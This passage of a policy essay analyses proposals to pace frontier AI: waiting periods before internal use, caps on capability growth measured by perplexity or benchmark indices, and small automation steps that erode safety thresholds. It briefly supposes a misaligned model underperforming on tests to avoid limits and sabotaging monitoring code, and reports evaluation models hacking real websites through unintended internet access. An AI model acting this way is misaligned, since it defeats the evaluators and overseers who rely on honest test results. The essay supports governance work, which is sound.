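| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | End of training, for a significantly more capable frontier model | Anything except improving future frontier models |
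| AI Futures Project | About nine months | End of training | Anything except AI research |
| annawang's design | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Filing of the model's hash | Safety testing, plus emergency work that the auditor approves |

The end of training can be hard to date because reinforcement learning can go on for weeks after pretraining. If the waiting period started when pretraining ended, it could end before the model was complete. Filing a hash of the model avoids this, because the waiting period counts only for the version whose hash was filed.

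A rule also has to specify whether customers must wait too. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes lags that apply only to a developer's own use of a model from uniform lags, which also apply to outsiders. Under a lag of the first kind, a competitor could buy access to a new model and use it for research while its developer was still waiting.

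Keeping a model from the public is no substitute for a waiting period. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause may protect the public from hackers, but it does little to slow AI research.

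### Starting a training run later

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay is separate from the 14-day wait, which restricts what an existing model may work on. The six-week delay doesn't stop Anthropic's current models from doing capability research.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors. Capabilities can be delayed by much less than six weeks because people and agents can keep improving the training method while they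 wait, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November.

The delay may improve safety mainly through the work staff do during it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

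### What a wait does to accelerating research

Waiting periods are meant for a situation in which each generation of models takes less time to build than the last. There is some evidence that AI research is heading that way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

Suppose the first generation takes *T* months to build, and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before. If *q* is less than 1, the total time approaches a ceiling, however many generations there are:

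*T* + *qT* + *q*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *q*)

With *T* = 6 months and *q* = 0.7 (invented numbers), the ceiling is 20 months. The sixth generation takes about 30 days and the tenth about a week. In theory, an unlimited number of generations would fit into those 20 months. In practice, some other limit, such as a shortage of chips, would apply first, but people could have very little time to react before it did.

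Now add a wait of *w* months after each generation, and assume for the moment that all capability research stops during it. The time for *n* generations becomes:

*T*(1 − *qⁿ*) / (1 − *q*) + *nw*

The first part still levels off at 20 months. The second part grows by *w* with every generation, so the total no longer has an upper limit. The table gives the totals in months, using 30-day months and taking 75 days as the middle of Amodei's range.

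| Generations | No wait | 14 days each | 75 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.6 | 20.4 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 24.1 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 29.3 | 70.0 |

A fixed wait slows research more as research speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to the six months the first generation takes, but about 46% to the 30 days the sixth takes. A regulator wouldn't have to predict when research would accelerate, because the wait would have little effect until then.

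These delays are upper bounds, because none of the four proposals stops research during the wait, and older models can keep working. With *q* = 0.7, a new model does in seven days what its predecessor does in ten. During a 14-day wait, the predecessor does work that would have taken the new model 9.8 days, so the wait delays research by only 4.2 days. Six of these waits would delay it by about 25 days instead of 84.

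On the same assumptions, six 75-day waits would add about four months instead of 15. The older models would also become fast enough to finish the fifth generation before the fourth had completed its wait. The rule would still keep the newest models out of research, but it would no longer guarantee 75 days between generations.

More detailed modelling gives delays of a similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They give the same reason, that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. For earlier milestones, Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates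 that a 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also calls his estimate generous. He assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Amodei's wording would not require.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the extra year or two that he hoped for in September. This seems right for a 60-day wait, unless the agency used its power to lengthen it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing power would gain about a year. elifland and romeo would ideally combine a cap on computing power with a wait, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait does more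 in the long run.

A nine-month lag would hold research back further. It would leave a company's researchers with a model one or two generations old if the company finished a new generation every six months, and nine generations old if it finished one every month.

### Is two weeks worth having?

Some critics think a 14-day wait is almost nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies it by six generations and gets 84 days of extra life before an AI catastrophe that he considers likely. He means this as a favourable estimate, since it assumes that Anthropic would need as many as six more generations to lose control of its models and that nobody makes progress during the waits. As the calculation above suggests, the second assumption could make the estimate several times too high.

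Anthropic can reply that a short trial is still useful practice, and Lifland agrees. Staff will have to decide which projects count as capability research, keep the new model out of them, and find out how much the wait slows their work. Lawmakers could learn from this before writing a longer wait into law, particularly if Anthropic published how often the rule stopped someone from using the model. This supports running the experiment, but it isn't much of a reason to limit the wait to 14 days.

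Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it unless competitors do too. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. Amodei doesn't accept that Anthropic is on that track, because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two disagree about whether Anthropic should be building these models at all, so a longer wait would not settle the dispute.

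The competitive worry is more reasonable for long waits than for short ones. If leading companies are only a few months apart, one that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead, though it would lose less than 90 days if its older models kept helping with development. This is why Amodei wants a law. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he writes, quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*. They note that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since his first essay.

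David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismisses Amodei's whole plan as "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying, but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. That is a serious concern about mandatory audits. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, because Amodei's framework applies only to companies at or near the frontier and the wait applies only to significantly more capable models, so a business that customised a small model would not have to wait.

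An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Lifland and colleagues expect slower American progress to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A nine-month lag might therefore not use up most of the American lead.

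### Saved-up work, small steps and continuous training

A company could spend the wait preparing work for the new model. Its staff and older agents might design a thousand experiments, write the code, and hand everything over on day 15. The rapid progress that followed would then make up for some of the delay.

The burst after the wait is limited because a company can't save up computing time. Experiments that need the new model still have to run after the wait, on chips with limited capacity. Older agents can run the other experiments during the wait, and the estimates that let older models keep working already allow for that. The problem would be worse if the rule also stopped the next training run. annawang decided against stopping it partly because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the company could apply them all at once when training resumed.

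Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves a different loophole. If a wait applied only to models at least 10% better than the one before on the regulator's scale, a company could release ten models internally, each 5% better than the last, and end up with one about 63% better than the model it started with, without ever waiting. annawang would compare each new model with the last one to complete its wait. The second 5% improvement would then trigger a wait, because the two compound to slightly more than 10%.

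The regulator would still need a good way to measure capability. annawang suggests a penalty for developers who claim that a model isn't covered and later find that it is, and a minimum capability level below which nobody has to wait. A nine-month lag depends only on a model's age, so it avoids measuring improvement, but it would treat a minor repair the same as a major advance. For emergencies, annawang would let the auditor approve early use of one named version, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage.

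Some developers may also stop building models in distinct generations. If a company trains one model continuously, a waiting period that begins when training ends would never begin. But the company still has to save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and run its agents on one of them. annawang's rule applies to each checkpoint. Training could continue without interruption, but with a 60-day wait, agents could do ordinary work only when running on a checkpoint filed at least 60 days earlier.

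Under annawang's design, continuing to train a checkpoint's own weights doesn't count as internal use. A model might therefore improve itself substantially during the wait by writing its own practice problems and learning from solving them. To close this gap, the rule would have to count writing training material as use, even when the material is for the same model.

Each of these rules also depends on knowing which model did what. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland points out that a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. He therefore thinks a waiting period needs the same audited records of computing power as a cap. An auditor could search those records for capability research that involved a model still in its waiting period.

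The auditor would need to separate capability research from the safety work that Anthropic exempts. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer, though they concede many edge cases. Anthropic's wording is more lenient because it depends on what the research is "aimed at". An engineer could use the new model to build a better tool for monitoring agents that might also help the agents finish their research faster. A test based on aims would allow this work, but one based on effects probably would not.

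### What should happen during the wait?

A waiting period improves safety only if someone examines the model during that time and can act on what they find.

Two weeks is probably too short for a thorough outside examination. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. A 14-day wait includes only ten business days. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of those weeks evaluating it. Today's models may need longer. annawang notes that some problems are hard to bring out in a short test, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or one agent works for a long time. A 60-day wait would allow a month for testing and another to deal with the results.

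Testers can save time by starting on a checkpoint before training ends. Google, for example, gave outside groups several weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Early tests can reveal what to look for, but the finished model may behave differently, so testers would need to repeat the most important tests on it.

A fixed wait ends on schedule even if the model fails every test. One alternative is to make the developer prove that the model is safe before using it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and they might approve a dangerous model.

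That is a good argument for a minimum wait that no safety argument can shorten. It is a much weaker argument against lengthening the wait when testers find something wrong, because catching a model sabotaging code is far easier than proving that it never will. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment before internal use begins, and let the government block that use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power, although he expects disputes over how officials use it. If the law included both a minimum wait and this power, testers would have time to find problems, and the government could keep a dangerous model out of use after day 60 or 90.

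A wait can also give safety researchers a head start. Under Anthropic's rule, they can use the new model for 14 days while capability researchers keep using the old one. This slightly eases the concern that automation speeds up capability research more than alignment research. The head start helps only if the company has enough safety researchers and computing power to use it. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

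The head start is risky because it gives safety work to a model that nobody has finished testing. A misaligned model could write a monitoring system with a flaw that keeps it from catching the model's successors. Lifland and colleagues think one benefit of a nine-month lag is that it delays the point at which a model can sabotage research or align the next model to itself. annawang's stricter rule offers some of the same protection during the wait, since it lets people test the new model but not put it to work. A company could compromise by letting the new model help with safety research that people can check, such as finding bugs, but not letting it work on monitoring systems until the tests are done.

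## Can the rate of AI improvement be capped?

An improvement-rate limit caps how much better AI models may get, whereas a waiting period only delays a company's use of a better model in its research. In late 2026, three members of Congress included such a cap in a draft bill, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to measure progress that companies could use to set common limits.

### Capability, growth and inputs

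A government could cap how capable models are, how fast they improve, or how fast companies add chips and other inputs to AI research.

Suppose the best models score 100 on some index of capability, gain 20 points a year, and could cause a catastrophe once they reach 150 (these numbers are invented). With no limit, they reach 150 in two and a half years. A growth cap of 10 points a year would extend that to five years. If researchers need four years to learn to control such a model, the growth cap is enough. If they need six, the models reach 150 a year before researchers can control them, and only a ceiling on capability below 150 would prevent that.

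A capability ceiling therefore suits dangers that come with a particular ability, such as evading human control, however slowly models acquire it. A growth cap helps when models improve too quickly, for example when testers have too little time to find one model's flaws before the next arrives. The cap would matter most if automation sharply accelerated research, because it would still limit improvement to 10 points a year.

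Limits on inputs work less directly. A company that can add only so many chips in a year can run only so many agents and experiments, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. But companies also learn to get more out of each chip. If a law let computing power double every year while better methods tripled what each chip could achieve, combined growth would be sixfold. If AI agents then found better methods so quickly that the threefold gain became tenfold, combined growth would rise to twentyfold and still be legal.

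| Ceiling on | Main risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Abilities that are dangerous at any speed | How fast models approach the ceiling |
| Growth in capability | Too little time to test models and adapt to them | How capable models eventually become |
| Growth in inputs | Research that speeds up because companies add chips | Gains from better methods |

### The SAFE AI Act draft

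Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are drafting the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, calls the SAFE AI Act the first bill to tackle the pace of AI development directly. That overlooks the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, but the draft seems to be the first to offer a limit on growth as an alternative to stopping.

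The draft would give this power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. The quoted wording contains no number and doesn't specify who would choose one. If companies set their own bounds and CAISI couldn't reject them, a company might pick a limit it never expected to reach.

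CAISI could also make companies maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research. That seems right, since research without people can't have meaningful human oversight. But CAISI would have to choose to impose the ban, whereas Khanna's bill would forbid self-improvement until an agency approved it. CAISI would also have to decide what "meaningful" means, which is as hard here as it is for an outright ban.

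The sponsors have drawn little attention to these powers. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs emphasised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and none of the three sponsors mentioned growth limits. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text, so the wording could change.

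The timetable is a bigger problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, companies would probably have faced no limit on growth until mid-2028. Pachocki has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

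Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would need a measure of capability that could survive a legal challenge, and nobody has agreed on one. Limiting computing power would take much less preparation, so Congress could start limits on inputs earlier.

### Perplexity as a shared number

Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

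During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, its surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 6.6 bits. The average over a text of *T* tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

*H* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

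Perplexity is 2 to the power *H*. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that surprisal is also the minimum number of bits needed to store the text using the model's predictions. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it into a smaller file.

Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a compressor. He argues that developers' other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression. If he is right, a single measure of compression would track most of what a regulator cares about.

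OpenAI published this number for its own models for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These figures must be logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity can't go below 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, which are common in machine learning, its models' uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.2. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7, or about two tokens, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

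He proposes shared limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. For example, they might first have to develop a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These limits would cap capability at successive levels, each with a condition for lifting it, rather than cap the rate of growth. But a regulator could set a yearly growth limit in the same units.

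Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. He expects new capabilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.7, but he hasn't proposed that range as a limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", but neither gave a number.

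Perplexity would suit a regulator in several ways. Nobody has to grade answers, and no model can reach a perfect score, because text is never completely predictable. A limit on perplexity would apply whether people or AI agents did the research, so companies would have no reason to argue about the agents' share of the work. Perplexity also falls when training methods improve, which a limit on chips would miss. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power alone, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post about the essay.

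### What perplexity misses

The biggest weakness of a cap on perplexity is that models can improve a lot while their perplexity barely changes. According to OpenAI's own figures, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Over roughly the same period, models learned to reason at length and work as agents, and they became far better at programming. These gains came mostly from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so a cap on perplexity would have barely affected OpenAI. Perplexity also doesn't change when a company gives the same model better tools or lets it work in a team.

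Pretraining has since begun to matter more again. Don't Worry About the Vase describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. A limit on perplexity would therefore cover more of today's progress than it would have in 2024, but companies could respond by moving effort back to reinforcement learning.

The shape of the curve may be partly a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text kept out of training. If Ord is right, perplexity might have tracked progress better than it appears to have, but OpenAI's published figures would be a poor starting point for a legal limit.

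Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models each have a total surprisal of 3,000 bits on the same 5,000-byte text. If one company splits the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, the models score 2.4 and 2.0 bits per token, although they predict the text equally well.

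Dividing by bytes of text instead gives both models 0.6. *Parameter Golf*, an account of a six-week effort to build a small language model, uses this measure, called bits per byte. A model that treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely scores 8. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, several OpenAI employees said that adjusting for tokens would not be hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. They seem to be right about the adjustment.

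Agreeing on the text would be harder. A model trained mostly on code will do well if the test contains a lot of code. If the test text leaks into a company's training data, its model's perplexity falls without the model becoming more capable. A regulator could write fresh text for every test, but then part of the measured year-to-year growth might come from easier text.

Companies could also deliberately make a model look weaker. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. For example, it could multiply every probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10% over thousands of nonsense tokens. The model would still rank the sensible tokens in the same order, but its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1. That is more than half the size of the drop from 0.99 to 0.8 that took OpenAI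 years to achieve.

An auditor with access to the model could detect and correct something that crude. It would be harder to catch a company that left certain kinds of text out of training because it expected them in the test. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

### Combining many benchmarks

A composite index can pick up gains from reinforcement learning and tools, because it depends on how well models do tasks. Lifland and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. In the usual form of this method, a model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* of:

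1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula helps explain why a benchmark stops being useful once models do very well on it, which researchers call saturation. Going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 51%. When scores are near the top of the scale, a few wrongly marked answers could therefore hide a large gain in capability or make one appear where there was none.

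An index needs a steady supply of harder tests to avoid this, and each new test changes what the legal limit means. If the regulator added a benchmark that happened to suit one company's models, that company could suddenly appear to break the cap. Keeping the tests private would make it harder for companies to train models to pass them or to fail them deliberately, but companies would also have less chance to find mistakes in them.

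Lifland and colleagues would have the government use the index to adjust the minimum shares of computing power that companies must devote to customers and to published safety research. Officials could raise the minimums if capability rose too fast, but the index would not be a legal ceiling. A measurement error would therefore make the rules somewhat too strict or too loose for a while, without causing anyone to be falsely accused of a crime.

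### How long a breach could go undetected

Any measure of capability will contain some error, and a growth cap has to compare two measurements. Suppose the cap is 10 index points a year and a company's models actually improve by 20. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of them land within 3 points of the truth. (These numbers are invented.)

A regulator measures the models at the start and again after *t* years, when they should be 10*t* points over the limit. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A cautious regulator might accuse the company only if the excess was more than two standard deviations, or about 8.5 points. The expected excess reaches that level after about ten months, when 10*t* = 8.5. By then the models have gained 17 points, well over the 10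 allowed for the whole year.

The regulator still has only a 50% chance of catching the breach at ten months, because half the time the errors make the excess look smaller than it is. It would have to wait about 20 months for a 98% chance.

The table gives the time until the expected excess reaches two standard deviations. In the last column, the regulator averages four independent tests at the start and four at the end, which halves the error.

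| True growth per year | One test each time | Four tests each time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 51 months | 25 months |
| 15 points | 20 months | 10 months |
| 20 points | 10 months | 5 months |
| 40 points | 3 months | 2 months |

Real tests are rarely independent, since several may share the same flaw, so the last column is optimistic. A growth cap can still be useful despite the error. With one test each time, the models are about 8.5 points over the limit when the excess becomes clear, however fast they are improving. In effect, the error gives every company a one-off allowance of 8.5 points, which matters little when the dangerous level is far away but a great deal when it is 5 points away.

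A regulator could shrink the bonus by publishing a ceiling that starts at a fixed level and rises by 10 points a year. It would then need to measure a company only once, at the end. If a company started at the ceiling and its models improved by 20 points a year, they would be two standard deviations above the ceiling after about seven months instead of ten. The drawback is that a company far below the ceiling could suddenly accelerate and face no limit until its models reached it. That may be acceptable if the worry is about the frontier.

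Lawmakers could also make companies prove that they had complied, but then even a generous limit on growth would come close to a ban. With the same errors, a company could show that it was clearly under a 10-point cap only if it measured a gain of no more than about 1.5 points in a year.

### Hidden models, poor test results and sudden jumps

So far the example assumes that the regulator can test every model and that each model performs as well as it can when tested. A company might keep its strongest model for internal use, where it could speed up research without appearing in public results. OpenAI's perplexity figures include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI published them voluntarily.

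The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Two competing bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to verify models. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could help with a growth limit if the government gave them access to unreleased models.

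Models may also do worse in tests than at work. Companies currently want high scores to attract customers, but a growth cap would give them a reason to want low ones. A misaligned model might underperform without anyone asking it to, if it recognised the test and preferred to avoid restrictions. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing and training them. Evaluators could compare test results with what the company's own agents achieve. If a model failed a coding test but its copies were writing most of the company's code, the evaluators would have good reason to distrust the test.

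A sudden jump in capability would be hard to handle under a cap even if everyone were honest. If a training run unexpectedly produces a model 30 points better than the last one, it uses up three years of a 10-point annual allowance. The company could delete the model, or lock it away for three years and risk its theft. Developers can often forecast perplexity from smaller runs, which would help them avoid crossing a perplexity limit by accident. But they can't reliably forecast what a model with that perplexity will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point.

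A model could therefore stay within its growth limit and still gain a dangerous ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software. Regulators would need separate tests for such abilities, regardless of the overall index.

Stein-Perlman also objects that a cap on models' capability, like a pause in training, would let unused training methods accumulate. If a foreign company stole the methods, or Congress repealed the cap, much of the delayed progress could happen at once. He would rather limit the computing power used for AI research, which would also slow the discovery of those methods. This is a strong reason to rely mainly on limiting inputs such as computing power, and to use capability measurements to check whether those limits are tight enough.

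Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would limit risk itself. For example, a company might need outside assessors to find that its work carried less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe each month. A company with strong evidence of safety could then improve its models quickly, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. But 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, which is a lot of risk to permit. Assessors would also have to estimate the risk largely by judgement, and Lifland and colleagues concede that this would make the rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

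## How could small steps of automation cross a line that no one chose?

A limit on automation works only if someone notices when a company is about to exceed it. AI companies could hand nearly all of their research over to AI agents through hundreds of ordinary decisions, without anyone noticing that point. For example, an engineer might let an agent fix bugs, then run tests, then plan them. A few years later, agents could be building the next model while people read summaries of the work.

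### The argument and its weak points

As an argument, the worry goes like this:

1. Each new piece of automation is useful and adds only a little to the risk that the company already accepts.
2. The company judges each piece by comparing it with the last one.
3. No piece therefore stands out as the one to refuse, so the company accepts them all.
4. The result is full recursive self-improvement, which few people would have approved if someone had asked them at the start.

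The argument depends heavily on the second premise. Suppose a manager lets staff reduce the hours they spend reviewing agents' work, as long as each cut is no more than 5% of the current hours. If they start at 40 hours a week, 50 cuts of 5% leave about three hours without breaking the rule. If the manager had instead set a minimum of 20 hours, half the original time, the 14th cut would have broken it.

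The third premise is easy to overstate, because a company might refuse any step. If full self-improvement is 20 steps away, and each step has a 95% chance of going ahead once the previous one has, the chance of completing all 20 is only about 36%. But a company that refuses a step in March can still take it in June. If the company reconsiders each refused step once, with the same 95% chance of going ahead, the chance of completing all 20 rises to about 95%. So a few refusals don't defeat the argument unless they last.

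Companies sometimes pause. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and kept holding back some smaller runs. Automation could also stall because the next step isn't useful. For example, agents are still weak at choosing what to research.

People might also be wrong to reject the end point in advance. Someone who had never used a coding agent might have disapproved of today's AI companies out of ignorance, and might change their mind for good reasons. The argument gives a reason to expect companies to keep going, but it doesn't prove that they should stop.

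*The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that people can sneer at all slippery slope arguments because so many are exaggerated. But people who confidently deny that a slope exists can also be wrong. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a study of how one decision can make another more likely, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) recalls a Princeton health official who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission later banned it even in restaurants and taverns.

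### How one step leads to the next

As AI agents take more actions for each human prompt, no particular number marks the point at which a person stops being in charge. The sorites paradox involves the same kind of vagueness. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet someone who keeps removing grains ends up with no heap. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* argues that slippery slopes in law and policy are mainly chains of justification. A team's reason for allowing 20 actions per prompt will usually justify 21. A regulator can avoid this by setting a numerical limit, as with speed limits. The limit will be arbitrary, but inspectors can tell when a company has exceeded it.

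An earlier step can also make the next one cheaper, which Volokh calls a cost-lowering slippery slope. A city that has already paid for street cameras can add face recognition for much less than the whole system would cost from scratch. The Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to a computing cluster for a good reason, to find out why training jobs were crashing. But once a company has built the accounts, logs and safeguards for that access, letting agents launch jobs as well may take little more than a change of permissions.

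Small steps can also change attitudes. Volokh argues that people tend to assume an existing rule is justified, so they become more willing to accept other proposals that rest on it. The same could happen with habits inside a company. In early 2025, letting Claude write nearly all of Anthropic's code would have been a major decision. Now that it writes more than 90%, an engineer may have to explain why an agent *shouldn't* do a task.

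The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but engineers examined it and judged it acceptable. After each safe return, the damage looked more normal and a little more was easier to accept the next time, so the standard shifted without anyone having to break a rule. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

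Anthropic's testing schedule is a small example of a company missing a standard and then loosening it. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. The three-day delay probably did no harm, and the reason for the extension was sensible, since rushing makes tests worse.

In a more worrying example, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic didn't notice until OpenAI's security failures prompted it to review old records. Until then, each run without an alarm could have seemed like evidence that the test environment was secure.

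Going back also becomes harder as people lose the skills and knowledge they would need. The typical Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so a return to writing code by hand might cut output to an eighth. Output could fall further because engineers would be out of practice and would have to maintain a lot of code that no person had ever read. It is unclear how quickly AI researchers lose their skills, but a company could get some idea by having a team work without agents for a week.

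### What happened to the companies' thresholds

Company safety frameworks should be a good defence against this kind of drift, because they name dangerous abilities in advance and set out what the company will do when a model develops them. The table lists the main changes to these frameworks that affect automated AI research, taken mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

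| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint that triggers more tests and faster work on safeguards, but no longer requires stronger safeguards automatically. It also adds a threshold for AI research | Self-replication at that level didn't need stronger safeguards, while automated research could outpace safety work |
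| March 2025 | Anthropic splits the research threshold into automating entry-level work and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops its "low" and "medium" risk levels and keeps "high" and "critical" | To focus on the risks that matter most |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to hold back models without adequate safeguards whatever its competitors do | Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace |
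| April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI progress has to double, not researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rules out cases where progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Anthropic never said that a model had crossed the entry-level threshold. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), models had saturated most of the tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after that decision, and the July version has no entry-level threshold.

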